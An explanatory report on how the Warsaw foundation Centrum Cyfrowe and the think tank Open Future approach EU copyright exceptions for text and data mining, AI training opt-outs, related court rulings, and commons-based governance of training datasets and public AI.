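# Centrum Cyfrowe and Open Future on generative AI, training data and copyright

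## The two organisations and the EU rules on mining text and data

Generative AI models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, learn from very large collections of text, pictures and sound. Copyright protects much of that material, and developers have used a lot of it without asking the owners. In the European Union, whether they had to ask depends mostly on two exceptions in a 2019 copyright directive, adopted three years before such models reached a wide public. Centrum Cyfrowe, a foundation in Warsaw, and Open Future, a European think tank, both defend those exceptions. They hold that EU law lets developers train on publicly available works under certain conditions, and that such works deserve care as a shared resource. Many rightsholders (the authors, performers, publishers and producers who own copyright or a related right) want developers to get permission first.

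### Centrum Cyfrowe, Open Future and COMMUNIA

The sociologist Alek Tarkowski established Centrum Cyfrowe in 2010 and ran it for ten years, according to his Open Future staff profile, *Alek Tarkowski*. It was part of another foundation, Projekt: Polska, until it split off in October 2015, according to Centrum Cyfrowe's *What we do*. Besides copyright, it works on digital skills, openness in public institutions and the social effects of technology. New directors took over at the start of 2021. Maria Drabczyk now chairs the board, heads policy and advocacy, and sits on the AI working group at Poland's digital ministry. Konrad Gliściński, a lawyer who also works at the Jagiellonian University, has led copyright research for the foundation.

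Open Future is younger than Centrum Cyfrowe and has a narrower focus. Tarkowski and Paul Keller set it up in 2020 as a foundation under Dutch law, and when it launched, the charitable fund Arcadia was backing it with €1 million over four years (Open Future, 2021). Keller, who directs policy, earlier founded the Dutch branch of Creative Commons, which publishes a widely used set of free licences. Tarkowski directs strategy, and Zuzanna Warso, a human-rights lawyer and member of the AI Act Advisory Forum, directs research.

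Tarkowski is the only founder the two organisations share, as Keller did not help found Centrum Cyfrowe. Tarkowski kept a connection to Centrum Cyfrowe after leaving it. Tarkowski's *About me* listed a seat on its Council alongside the job at Open Future.

Both organisations are also involved in COMMUNIA, an association for the public domain that grew out of a research network funded by the European Commission. Centrum Cyfrowe says COMMUNIA was founded in 2011, while Nexa Center's *Communia* dates its incorporation under Belgian law to spring 2012. COMMUNIA (2025) reported that its members had re-elected Keller as president and elected Drabczyk as a vice-president. The association defines the public domain more broadly than usual, including the uses that open licences and copyright exceptions allow as well as works that copyright has never covered or no longer covers. On that definition,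 an exception for mining is part of the public domain, so narrowing it takes something away from the public.

The two organisations still write their own submissions and argue somewhat differently. On 28 February 2024 each sent the Polish culture ministry a letter about a draft law on text and data mining. Centrum Cyfrowe (2024) started from the rights of users, citing judgments in which the EU's Court of Justice held that copyright exceptions confer rights on people who use works. Open Future (2024) instead began with the balance of interests that legislators had struck in 2019. But the organisations share a founder, an association and much of a policy programme, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated organisations would be.

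### Where the copying happens

Copyright does not reach facts or ideas, and nobody needs permission to read a web page. It does give owners control over reproduction, the making of copies, and a computer can hardly analyse a work without copying it. Recital 8 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) draws the consequence: mining can involve acts that copyright protects, and where no exception applies, whoever carries them out needs the owner's authorisation. (A recital is one of the numbered paragraphs that set out the reasons for an EU law. It guides interpretation but does not bind as an article does.)

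According to Keller and Warso (2023), in *Defining best practices for opting out of ML training*, developers copy works twice when training a model, first when they compile a dataset and again when they load the data into a computer's memory. They assume that the finished model contains no copies of the works, and they treat the known cases of "memorised" works as rare failures. This assumption matters because an exception for copies made during analysis does not obviously cover a product that can reproduce the works.

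LAION-5B, a public dataset for training models on images and text, illustrates the chain. The German non-profit LAION and its collaborators released it in 2022. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describe how they built it. They began with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and searched the pages' code for images with an "alt-text", the short description that a screen reader uses in place of a picture. This gave them pairs of image addresses and captions. They then downloaded the images using roughly 300 small cloud machines, each of which could process 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. Together, the machines could process about 12 to 18 million links an hour, which helps explain why asking permission for each picture was not practical.

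The team needed the images to check that the captions fitted, which they did with CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture or a piece of text into a vector (a long list of numbers). If a picture and its caption have similar content, their vectors point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between them is higher. The team threw out English pairs with a cosine below 0.28 and all other pairs with a cosine below 0.26. This removed around 90 per cent of some 50 billion candidates.

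They published a table of 5.85 billion rows: 2.32 billion with English captions, 2.26 billion with captions in other languages and 1.27 billion with captions in no language that the software could identify. Each row holds the address of an image but not the image itself, along with its caption, its dimensions, the similarity score, and scores for watermarks and for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content.

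The copying in this chain happens when LAION downloads a picture. LAION had to hold each picture on its machines, at least for a while, to compare it with its caption. The address listed in a table reproduces nothing of the picture. The captions are copied text as well, though many are too slight to matter much; one of the published samples is "sun snow dog". Robert Kneschke, a photographer, sued LAION in Hamburg over the download of a single photograph. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* lists the case as pending at Germany's highest civil court.

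Training on the dataset creates more copies. A developer that uses parts of LAION-5B, as the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion did, has to download the pictures from their web addresses and load them into memory. The developer needs its own legal basis for these copies. Even if LAION was entitled to download a photograph, a company that later downloads it to build a product may not be.

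### The 2019 directive, article by article

Each member state has to write an EU directive into its own law, which is normally what binds citizens and companies. The wording of a Polish or German statute can therefore matter a great deal, but the directive's definitions are meant to hold across the Union. Article 2(2) of the 2019 directive defines text and data mining (TDM) as "any automated analytical technique" that examines digital text and data to produce information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. The list is open-ended, and the definition does not address what the miner does with the information. Keller and Warso conclude that it covers machine learning, which relies heavily on correlations between features of the training data. Critics dispute whether it covers models that produce new texts and pictures.

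Article 3, the research exception, lets research organisations and heritage institutions, such as public libraries, museums and archives, copy works to mine them for scientific research. A research organisation must work on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or serve a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. It may work with a company and use the company's tools, but it loses its status if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to the results.

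Owners cannot opt out of the research exception, and they cannot use subscription terms to prohibit mining, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The New Copyright Directive*. Owners may take proportionate steps to keep their servers secure. Researchers may keep their copies, under adequate security, for as long as research requires, for example to let others verify a result. Under Recital 17, member states should not provide for compensation, on the grounds that an exception limited to scientific research would do owners minimal harm.

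Article 3 is an exception to the rights over copying and over extraction from databases, but it does not permit researchers to share the collected works. Centrum Cyfrowe objected that honest research depends on sharing data with colleagues elsewhere so that they can check and repeat the work. It urged Poland to treat Article 3 as a minimum and to use the wider research exceptions that a 2001 directive allows. In June 2026 the foundation published a study of research exceptions across Europe with the Jagiellonian University's Future Law Lab. COMMUNIA's *Barriers to Research* (2026) introduced the study. Centrum Cyfrowe's *Our response to European Commission’s review of the CDSM Directive* summarises its submission to that review the same year, in which the foundation called European copyright "overly fragmented, complex, and risk-inducing" and asked for a single regulation on users' rights.

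Commercial developers rely on Article 4, the general exception. Anyone may use it, for any purpose, and may keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. It also covers computer programs, which Article 3 does not, so a university that wants to mine source code has to use Article 4 and respect any opt-outs.

Both exceptions require lawful access. Access is lawful if it comes through a subscription or an open-access licence, or if the work is freely available online, but not if it comes from evading a paywall. Most of what a web crawler finds is free to read, so this requirement is easier to meet than it may sound.

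Under the opt-out in Article 4(3), the general exception applies only if rightsholders have not "expressly reserved" the use of their works "in an appropriate manner". For works publicly available online, the reservation must be machine-readable, and recital 18 mentions metadata and a website's terms and conditions. Offline, a contract or a unilateral declaration can be enough. Once an owner has opted out, a company needs a licence to mine the work, but a university doing scientific research does not, because Article 4 does not affect Article 3. A university laboratory may therefore download the pictures listed in LAION-5B for its research, while a company building an image generator has to leave out those whose owners have opted out.

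Under Article 4, owners who don't opt out are treated as having given permission. Open Future defends this default by pointing to orphan works, the books, photographs and films whose owners nobody can find. If the law required consent in advance, all of these would be unavailable for mining, even though no one intends to use the rights. With an opt-out, owners who actively manage their works can withhold them and everything else stays available. The argument is good for abandoned material, but less convincing for a working illustrator who has never heard of Article 4 and whose work a crawler can't distinguish from abandoned material.

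### What the AI Act adds

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 as a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. It leaves copyright law unchanged but places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into their products. The European Copyright Society (2025) notes that negotiators added the copyright duties at the final stage, amid growing concern about creators' protection and pay.

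The AI Act places two copyright-related duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission's *Article 53* page gives their current wording. Providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the 2019 directive, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training, on a template from the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for such models. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements but must still meet both of these duties. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market by then, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

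Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice commit to setting out their policy in a single document and to copying only lawfully accessible works when they crawl the web. Under the European Commission's *Recital 108*, the AI Office monitors whether a provider has a policy and a summary, but does not check the training data work by work. An author who suspects infringement still has to go to court under ordinary copyright law, and may be able to use the summary as a starting point.

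### The positions in the debate

Open Future and Centrum Cyfrowe support the EU's text and data mining exception with its opt-out, but neither treats it as permission for everything AI developers have done. In its staff rules on AI tools, Centrum Cyfrowe refers to "wide-spread intellectual property infringement" in the training of models. Open Future wants AI companies to pay a levy as well as respect opt-outs.

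Supporters of licensing with prior consent want to reverse the default, so that developers may not use a work unless its owner has given permission. The Polish draft of February 2024 would have had roughly that effect for generative models by excluding them from both exceptions.

Others favour rules without an opt-out. Keller and Warso cite Japan as a country with a blanket exception for anyone and any purpose. In Poland, the association of digital-technology employers at Lewiatan, a business confederation, argued in Śląska Opinia's *Eksperci* (2024) that models should be free to "look at", "study" and "learn from" works, much as people learn from books, because copyright protects expression and not ideas or facts. Copyright does leave ideas and facts free, but a developer who trains a model on a library book makes a copy of it, unlike a person who reads it.

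## Whether the exceptions cover generative AI, and whether opt-outs work

### Poland's proposed exclusion

In February 2024 Poland was still writing the 2019 directive into its own law. The culture ministry's draft would have excluded the creation of generative AI models from both exceptions. The ministry reasoned that few people in 2019 could see what AI was capable of, and that by 2024 it was producing "works" with an artistic and commercial value close to that of human ones. It therefore seemed fair to the ministry to assume that the permitted use "was not conceived for artificial intelligence", in Open Future's translation. The exclusion would have bound universities as well as companies, because it applied to the research exception too.

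Open Future and Centrum Cyfrowe (2024) both disputed this account of 2019 in replies sent on 28 February. Both cited explanations that the European Parliament and the Commission had published after the vote on the directive, which present Article 4 as a contribution to "data analytics and artificial intelligence". They also cited Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, who had told Parliament in March 2023 that the exceptions balanced protecting rightsholders, "including artists", against facilitating mining, "including by AI developers". Both also pointed to the AI Act, then close to adoption, which would require model providers to respect opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the directive.

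The AI Act is stronger evidence than the 2019 statements, because its requirement that makers of generative models respect Article 4 opt-outs makes little sense unless Article 4 covers training. The statements show that legislators had AI in mind, but they refer to it alongside data analytics and do not mention systems that write or draw.

Both organisations also argued that TDM is an autonomous concept of EU law, which no member state may narrow. According to Open Future, Poland would have been the only country to narrow it. Centrum Cyfrowe added that EU law had no definition of the "generative models" that the ministry wanted to exclude. This argument holds only if the common definition of TDM covers training, but it does not depend on what anyone foresaw in 2019.

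Open Future warned that the exclusion would make further work impossible on PLLuM, an open, non-commercial Polish language model that a consortium of Polish research institutions had begun in 2023. Centrum Cyfrowe named PLLuM as an example of research that the exclusion might stop altogether, and feared that Polish scientists would lose their place in international consortia. Open Future's "impossible" is probably too strong, since the consortium could still have used licensed texts and texts out of copyright. It would have needed permission for most other modern Polish writing.

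The final act left out the exclusion and took effect on 20 September 2024. The two letters were part of a wider public consultation, so their influence is hard to judge from the outcome alone.

### The argument that training is more than mining

Poland's change of position did not settle what the EU definition means. Tylec and colleagues argue that TDM is only one of the techniques developers use in training, so an exception for mining cannot cover the whole process. The definition gives this some support, since it describes analysis done to generate information. A researcher who counts how often newspapers use a word produces information about newspapers, whereas the developer of an image generator analyses pictures as one stage in building a system whose output may compete with them. On this reading, the exception permits only the copying needed for analysis.

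Critics can also invoke the "three-step test", which generally limits copyright exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and do not unreasonably harm the rightsholder. Copying much of the public web to build a product that competes with the web's authors is hard to reconcile with that test.

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, Germany's music collecting society, against OpenAI. Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training* discusses the ruling as a case of memorisation that goes beyond text and data mining. Keller and Warso assume that models rarely reproduce works, and this assumption becomes weaker the more often models are found to do so. But the memorisation objection concerns what a model retains, and leaves open whether a developer may train on works that the model does not retain.

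The defenders answer from the directive's open-ended definition. The numbers inside a trained model record correlations in the data, and the definition names correlations.

### The Advocate General's opinion in Like Company

The dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice in Like Company v Google, the first case on generative AI to come before it. Like Company, which runs Hungarian web portals, accuses Google of training the Gemini models on its articles and of reproducing them in the chatbot's answers between June 2023 and May 2024. A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice four questions, two of them about training: whether it involves reproduction and, if so, whether Article 4 permits it.

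In an opinion delivered on 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General who advises the judges on the case, urged the Court not to answer the training questions, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. In addition, the company was relying on the press publishers' right, which covers only online uses of their publications, and training is not such a use.

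Szpunar still analysed the questions, and found that training involves acts of reproduction, so the claim that a model merely "learns" as a reader does doesn't take training outside copyright. Based on the mining exception's wording, context and purpose, Szpunar concluded that it generally covers these copies. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) also examined each condition of the three-step test and concluded that the test "does not call for a different interpretation".

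*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the limits of this permission. Developers may not take works from plainly illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, or break technical protection. They must also respect opt-outs. Rightsholders who want to know whether a developer has done so are meant to check the training summary that the AI Act requires, but it will often be too general to answer this for a single article.

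Szpunar was stricter about what a chatbot publishes. Gemini can fetch web pages while it prepares an answer, and it is allowed to repeat the facts it finds there because the publisher's right does not cover them. It could infringe that right by getting round a paywall, or by reusing the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. A right to train on an article therefore does not include a right to reproduce it in an answer.

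On training, the opinion supports the reading that Open Future and Centrum Cyfrowe defended in 2024, but it does not bind the judges, and Szpunar described some of its views on training as provisional. If the Court follows the opinion in full, it will leave the training questions unanswered. The judges were only starting their deliberations when the opinion appeared, and Cornelißen reported the next day that the Court had set no date for judgment. Two more Hungarian cases on generative AI and copyright are also pending, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026).

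Some scholars would welcome a narrow judgment. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which mostly foreign multinationals sell AI as a service and creators are no better off in terms of consent or pay.

### What counts as a reservation: Kneschke v LAION

If training is a form of mining, an owner who objects to it has to rely on the opt-out, and the law is vague about what form an opt-out must take. The Hamburg courts considered this in Kneschke's case against LAION, which had downloaded a photograph from a platform whose terms of use reserved rights in ordinary prose.

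The Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the research exception. It accepted that a non-profit organisation working to advance knowledge of AI counts as a research organisation, and it rejected the argument that LAION was too close to Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. The court also suggested that the general exception would not have helped LAION, because the reservation in the platform's terms might well be machine-readable, given that language models can process ordinary text.

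In Open Future's *LAION vs Kneschke* (2024), Keller welcomed the ruling mainly because it protected public datasets. Kneschke could find his picture in LAION-5B only because LAION had published the list, whereas a company with a private dataset reveals nothing. Keller thought Kneschke had sued the wrong party and might have done better against Stability AI, which could not rely on the research exception. Keller also saw a problem for datasets such as Common Crawl, which contain parts of the works themselves, because in most member states the research exception does not cover sharing.

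The Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025 on wider grounds, holding that both exceptions covered the download. To be machine-readable, a reservation must allow software to interpret it and exclude the work automatically. Kneschke had not shown that software could do this with the platform's terms at the time of the download, in the second half of 2021. The terms also did not mention mining by name, so software would have had to infer that they covered it.

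In Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), Keller agreed with the test but doubted that it would produce the same result for a download made in 2025, when language models could read such terms. Courts elsewhere already disagreed. An Amsterdam court had required reservations that automated systems can detect and process in practice, while a Danish court accepted a scraping ban on a policy page that anyone could open in a browser. Szpunar, whose view is close to the Hamburg court's, would accept terms of use if current crawlers reliably understand them. A reservation that had no effect in 2021 may therefore have become fully effective five years later without any change in its wording.

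Neither Hamburg ruling decides whether companies may train generative models under the general exception. Keller wrote in 2024 that the first one confirmed that the exceptions cover the use of works in the context of training. That was a generous reading, because the dispute concerned only the copy LAION made to check a caption. Keller distinguished more carefully between such copying and training itself in 2025, and Hannes Snellman notes that the appeal court expressly confined its reasoning to steps before training. Kneschke's further appeal is pending.

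### Open Future's designs for an opt-out

Keller and Warso found in September 2023 that no standard for opting out was generally accepted. When the EU adopted the directive, many observers expected robots.txt to become the standard. Site owners use this file to list the pages that crawlers should leave alone, but compliance is voluntary. Opt-outs also take effect with a delay, because up to a year and a half could pass between the selection of training data and the release of a model, and developers cannot easily make a finished model unlearn a particular work. Keller and Warso wanted the Commission to publish a list of free, documented protocols, so that creators would know which to use and developers would know which to obey. They wanted an independent standard, run as a public good, to replace the list later.

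Eight months later, *Considerations for opt-out compliance policies by AI model developers* (Keller, 2024) addressed the technical implementation of opt-outs. A workable opt-out has to identify the work, specify the uses it forbids, reach the developer by some channel and have a defined effect.

Identifying the work covered by an opt-out is difficult. A robots.txt rule applies to a web address. That suits a newspaper with its own site, but a photographer who posts on someone else's platform cannot set the rule, and it does not cover copies of a picture on other sites. The law firm Garrigues makes the same point about small creators whose work circulates by email or messaging. A mark in an image file's metadata stays with the picture until someone removes the metadata. Keller therefore proposed a public registry based on the International Standard Content Code, an identifier that software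 derives from a file's content. A developer would generate the code for each file in a dataset and look it up in the registry. Keller conceded that nobody had tried the code on billions of files, and that checking claims and settling disputes would be expensive.

Keller was also concerned that a reservation against all mining forbids too much. Search engines mine text and pictures, and so does software that many rightsholders like because it recognises pirated copies. Open Future's *A vocabulary for opting out of AI training* (2025) proposed a common set of terms to deal with this, and Keller submitted a version to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet.

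*Opt-Out Vocab* (Keller, 2025) defines three categories, each inside the one before. TDM has the directive's definition. AI training means training any AI model. Generative AI training means training general-purpose models that can generate text, images or other synthetic content, or other models whose purpose is to generate it. In the IETF working group's draft, a preference about a wide category also applies to the narrower ones inside it unless the owner states otherwise.

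Suppose a photographer puts a portfolio online, free to view, and reserves only generative AI training.

- **A search company** may copy and analyse the pictures to index them. That is TDM, and the photographer has reserved nothing at that level. It makes no difference if the search tool uses AI.
- **A developer of a classifier**, say one that tells oak leaves from ash leaves, may train on the pictures, because the model only sorts images. The answer would probably change if the developer built the classifier by training a general-purpose model that can also produce pictures, since the definition turns on what such a model is able to do.
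- **A company building an image generator** must leave the pictures out or negotiate a licence. A university could still use them to train a generator under the research exception.

If the photographer had reserved TDM as a whole, all three would have lost the general exception, though the search company might have relied on another, such as the exception for transient copies. The narrower reservation leaves the search company free to include the pictures in its results but does not require it to.

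The scheme depends on other people adopting it, as Keller said in AI lab TL;DR's *A Vocabulary for Opting Out of AI Training and TDM*, and adoption has been slow. By December 2025 the IETF group, where Keller helps to edit the vocabulary, had defined only two terms in its draft and had no consensus on either. Meanwhile, the network company Cloudflare and a group of mostly American online publishers had introduced rival schemes, each with its own terms. Open Future's *Divergent Mechanisms Elusive Vocabularies* (2026) surveyed the field in January. That month Open Future (2026) also sent the Commission an assessment of the competing mechanisms, for a consultation on a list of protocols that model providers would have to follow. Keller and Warso had asked for a similar list in 2023. Keller fears that, without open standards, opt-outs will become the basis for a new layer of middlemen who charge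 for access to the open web.

On 30 October 2026 the largest developers, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, said on their own initiative that they would honour a single robots.txt entry against AI training, based on a draft by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Gemeinsames robots.txt-Signal gegen KI-Training* that a site's owner addresses the rule to a purpose and no longer has to list every company's crawler. Keller had proposed much the same in 2024 under the name "generic user-agents". Under the draft, a general ban on all crawlers does not count as an objection to training, so owners who thought they had opted out that way need to add the new entry.

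When Sasson (2026) reported on the signal two days later in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, none of the three companies was honouring it yet. Its meaning also varies. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that at Google it will stop Gemini from using a page to answer questions, as well as keep the page out of training. Keller wanted a common vocabulary so that one statement would mean the same thing to every developer.

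### Take-up and cost

Better opt-out standards help only the creators who use them, and Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who once ran the audio team at Stability AI, objects that few do. The evidence comes from AudioSparx, a music library whose recordings Stability AI used for training, where about 10 per cent of the musicians opted out. The other 90 per cent may have been content, or they may have missed the offer. Take-up may well be lower on the open web, because a library can write to its own musicians but nobody can write to everyone who has put a picture online. Figures that Keller and Warso reported in 2023 also suggest low take-up. Spawning, a start-up that registers opt-outs, had collected 80 million by that March, but only 40,000 of them, one in 2,000, came from individual creators.

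Open Future proposes collective action as a partial answer. In its letter to the Polish ministry, it noted that Pictoright in the Netherlands and SACEM in France had opted out on behalf of their members to sell licences, and it urged governments to support such arrangements. ZAiKS, the Polish collective management organisation, has also made a blanket reservation, which helps members who would never have acted for themselves. But Keller's 2024 brief did not cover blanket opt-outs in press releases and website statements, because it dealt only with explicitly machine-readable reservations. Under the Hamburg test, a declaration that ZAiKS publishes in one place would do little to protect a song lyric on a fan's website unless software could connect the two. A public registry could make that connection, so the lack of one is a bigger problem for collective management organisations than for a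 newspaper with its own robots.txt file.

Authors at the London School of Economics argue that opt-outs raise AI developers' costs and keep new firms out of the market. A large developer can pay people to track every opt-out protocol and buy licences for works that are opted out, while a start-up may not be able to. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta paid for, calls the European opt-out balanced but says it gives up some of the economic growth that an unrestricted exception could bring. Meta trains models and would gain from such an exception.

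Keller responds to the concern about cost by proposing standardisation. Complying with a few shared identifiers would be cheaper than complying with dozens, and a newcomer could use a public registry as easily as an established firm. This would make it cheaper to find out who has opted out, but a small developer would still have to pay for those works or do without them. In 2026 Open Future proposed replacing opt-outs for publicly available content.

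## Training data as a commons, and public AI

Copyright exceptions and opt-outs determine whether a developer may copy a work for training, but not who looks after the dataset afterwards, who may use it next, or what the people who appear in it can do if they object. Open Future came to these questions through photographs whose owners had agreed to let others reuse them.

### Flickr photographs and face recognition

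In *AI_Commons*, Tarkowski and Warso (2023) describe how openly licensed photographs came to be used for face recognition. Creative Commons licences, which date from 2002, let creators give everyone advance permission to reuse a work on a few standard conditions, such as naming the author. By 2014 the photo-sharing site Flickr held almost 400 million pictures under these licences. That year researchers from Yahoo Labs, Snapchat and two other organisations used about a quarter of them to build YFCC100M, a dataset for computer vision, and other groups then drew on it for their own datasets. One of these was MegaFace, with 3 million photographs for training and testing face recognition. In 2019 the researcher Adam Harvey drew public attention to MegaFace as a collection of photographs of people who had not consented to being included. Over the years developers used datasets of this kind in hundreds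 of projects, some of them for surveillance or the military.

The licence could not settle the privacy question, because it came from the photographer, and the person in the picture has separate rights. Photo-sharing sites tend to assume that photographers asked their subjects, which Tarkowski and Warso call "frequently legal fiction". Even when a subject did agree, nothing passes that agreement on to someone who downloads millions of pictures. People also cannot withdraw from a dataset if they don't know they are in it.

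The licence also did little to prevent exploitation. Photographers had agreed to reuse in general, but hardly anyone in the early 2000s expected that to include surveillance software. Harvey also found that dataset makers had failed to credit photographers and had ignored bans on commercial use. Some experts told Open Future that these breaches might not matter, since fair use in the United States or the mining exceptions in Europe could allow the copying without any licence. This is awkward for Open Future, because the general exception it defends can also free a developer from the conditions of a photographer's free licence.

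The study compared two ways of governing such material. In an "open access commons", works are in the public domain or under an open licence, and there are almost no rules beyond the licence. A stronger commons adds rules on access and use from outside copyright, such as privacy law, research ethics and community norms. Tarkowski and Warso favoured the stronger kind for AI training datasets. They reported a strong consensus for it, but this came from Open Future's own consultations, so it is weak evidence of what photographers or developers in general think. In an Open Future survey, people who share openly licensed photographs were unsure whom to hold responsible for the use of faces.

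### Six principles for running a dataset

The stronger model became a set of six principles in March 2024. Tarkowski and Warso (2024), in *Commons-based data set governance for AI*, wrote them for policymakers and for whoever builds and runs a dataset. They ask the following of its operator:

1. Share as much as possible while keeping necessary restrictions. The operator works out who would gain from open access and whom it could harm, and sets the terms accordingly. One option is a gate, where users identify themselves and request access.
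2. Be transparent and document the data. The operator records where the data came from and how people collected, cleaned and labelled them. This applies even if the data themselves stay closed.
3. Respect the decisions of data subjects and creators. The operator follows consent rules and opt-outs where the law provides them and adopts voluntary equivalents elsewhere. There are exceptions, for instance research that the law allows without consent.
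4. Protect the commons. Contributors and maintainers need support, paid data workers need fair wages, and companies that profit from the data should give something back.
5. Ensure quality. The operator checks for bias and illegal material, keeps AI-generated content apart from human work and, where possible, builds the dataset for a particular purpose.
6. Establish a trusted institution and involve the community. Somebody has to manage access, enforce licences, monitor use and negotiate with AI developers. People with a stake in the data should take part in decisions, so the operator first has to work out who they are.

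Most of this goes well beyond EU copyright law, and the principles are not binding. Tarkowski and Warso suggest that lawmakers and public funders could include them in regulation, grant conditions and procurement rules.

Common Voice, a Mozilla project that collects recordings of speech, is one of the paper's examples. Mozilla and the FAIR Forward initiative worked with three language communities to gather recordings in Kinyarwanda, Kiswahili and Luganda, languages for which developers had little data. Volunteers gave almost 4,000 hours of audio, which developers used to build models. The project does well on several of the six principles. It had a clear purpose, the speakers chose to take part, and the communities were involved from the start. It also shares the recordings openly, although a voice is personal data.

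The first and third principles conflict here. Suppose a Luganda speaker objects to a company having used the recordings to build a product for identifying callers. Under the third principle, speakers should have a say, and Tarkowski and Warso give the example of someone who allows a use in one context and refuses it in another. But under open sharing, the company has already downloaded the files and did not need permission. Mozilla could leave the recording out of the next release, but that would not remove the copies already in circulation.

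Te Hiku Media, a Māori non-profit, also collected donated recordings to build language tools, but it wrote its own licence, which combines sharing with community control. It can therefore turn users away, but every outside researcher has to ask permission. The white paper has no rule for which principle should take priority and leaves operators to weigh benefits and harms case by case. Control seems the better choice for a community that fears others will profit from its language. But Common Voice wants more developers to work on neglected languages, and having to ask permission would put some of them off.

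### Data that nobody can publish

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, has also defined open-source AI. Its definition requires developers to share information about their training data, but not necessarily the data itself. Critics of this kind of rule say that nobody can properly audit or reproduce a model without the data, and that Google's Gemma, whose training data are secret, might pass as open. Defenders cite privacy law, consent and communities that do not want outsiders to take over their data.

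The Initiative and Open Future held a workshop on the subject in Paris in October 2024. Tarkowski (2025) reported the results in *Data Governance in Open Source AI* and asked open-source developers to make two changes. The first is to move beyond open data alone to data commons, which also include data with gated or conditional access. The second is to serve libraries, archives, authors and the people whom the data describe, as well as AI developers. A developer tends to see a library's holdings as training data, but the library has duties to its readers and donors and may refuse to share if developers ignore those duties.

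The paper sorts data into four types. Open data, such as OpenStreetMap's maps, are free for anyone to use. Anyone can view public data, such as Common Crawl's web pages. Access to obtainable data requires a licence, a subscription or some other permission. Unshareable data can't be published because of confidentiality, privacy law or ownership.

The paper has little on data that cannot be shared. Participants concentrated on open and public data, and Tarkowski says only that their solutions can be adapted to other data, with specialised institutions managing material such as health records. The 2024 white paper has a better example, Findata, the Finnish authority for secondary uses of health data. Researchers apply for a permit and then work with aggregated data inside a secure computing environment. A dataset run this way is far from open, but it can still meet the second principle, since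 its operator can publish a description of the records without releasing them.

### Public AI and the Data Labs

Data that anyone may use are most useful to whoever has the most computing power. Open Future calls this the "paradox of open", because sharing can both challenge concentrated power and strengthen it. This problem led the organisation from its work on datasets to propose public AI, meaning models and infrastructure that serve public purposes under public funding or control.

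*White Paper on Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), written for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, describes a "gradient of publicness" from fully private to fully public. In the talk *A data pathway to building public AI*, Tarkowski explains that a project's place on the gradient depends on whether people can access the system and build on it, whether it serves a public goal such as education or health, and whether the public governs or oversees it. The state need not own the system. A company's freely downloadable model could be accessible without being under public control, so Tarkowski treats open-source release as necessary for public AI but not sufficient.

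The white paper offers three routes, through computing power, data and models, and Tarkowski argues that the data route fails on its own. If no public or open-source developer is ready to use a shared dataset, either large companies get most of the benefit or the dataset's operator has to restrict access so tightly that the public gets little. The proposal therefore includes a "capstone model", a highly capable open-source model that others could adapt.

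Open Future hopes to apply this in the EU's planned Data Labs. These would be attached to the AI Factories, the EU's publicly supported computing centres, and bring together data from many sources and check their quality. Tarkowski wants them to build on data commons. Otherwise public bodies would pay to collect and clean data that dominant firms then use for private gain. In its *European Data Union Strategy consultation response* (2025), Open Future warned the European Commission against a "more data is better" approach and asked for a commons of both open and gated data.

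*European Public AI Policy Brief* (Tarkowski and Sieker, January 2026) gives the labs a more definite role as stewards of a European data commons, with collective governance and licences that favour the public interest. Tarkowski and Sieker also ask the EU to confirm that its text and data mining rules cover training on lawfully accessible data. Open Future thus wants the commons alongside the copyright exceptions for mining.

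Three months later, Keller and Singh (2026), in *Sovereign data commons and public data infrastructure*, pointed out a gap in the Commission's plan. Data Labs would process data but not store them long term. They propose a public storage network spread across institutions and member states. Institutions that contribute data would have a say in proportion to their participation. Research, education and journalism would get preferential access, while companies that want bulk copies might have to accept conditions or contribute to the costs.

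This design gives institutions more power than the six principles might suggest. A national library that contributes millions of scans would have a lot of influence. The people who wrote the books, or who appear in a photographic archive, would depend on the "civil society representation" that Keller and Singh mention as a possibility.

### Centrum Cyfrowe on sharing between researchers

Operators of a commons need the right to share data, but European researchers often lack that right for copyrighted works. In its February 2024 letter to the Polish culture ministry, Centrum Cyfrowe gave the example of two institutions in a research consortium. Polish law let each use works internally, but it was unclear whether they could build a joint collection to train and test an AI system. The foundation wanted the law to expressly allow joint collections, including across borders, and to cover researchers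 who work outside any institution. It also opposed a proposal to limit researchers to 20 per cent of a work, which could prevent a scholar from analysing whole novels. Publishers have reason to be wary of wider sharing, because each additional institution increases the risk of copies leaking.

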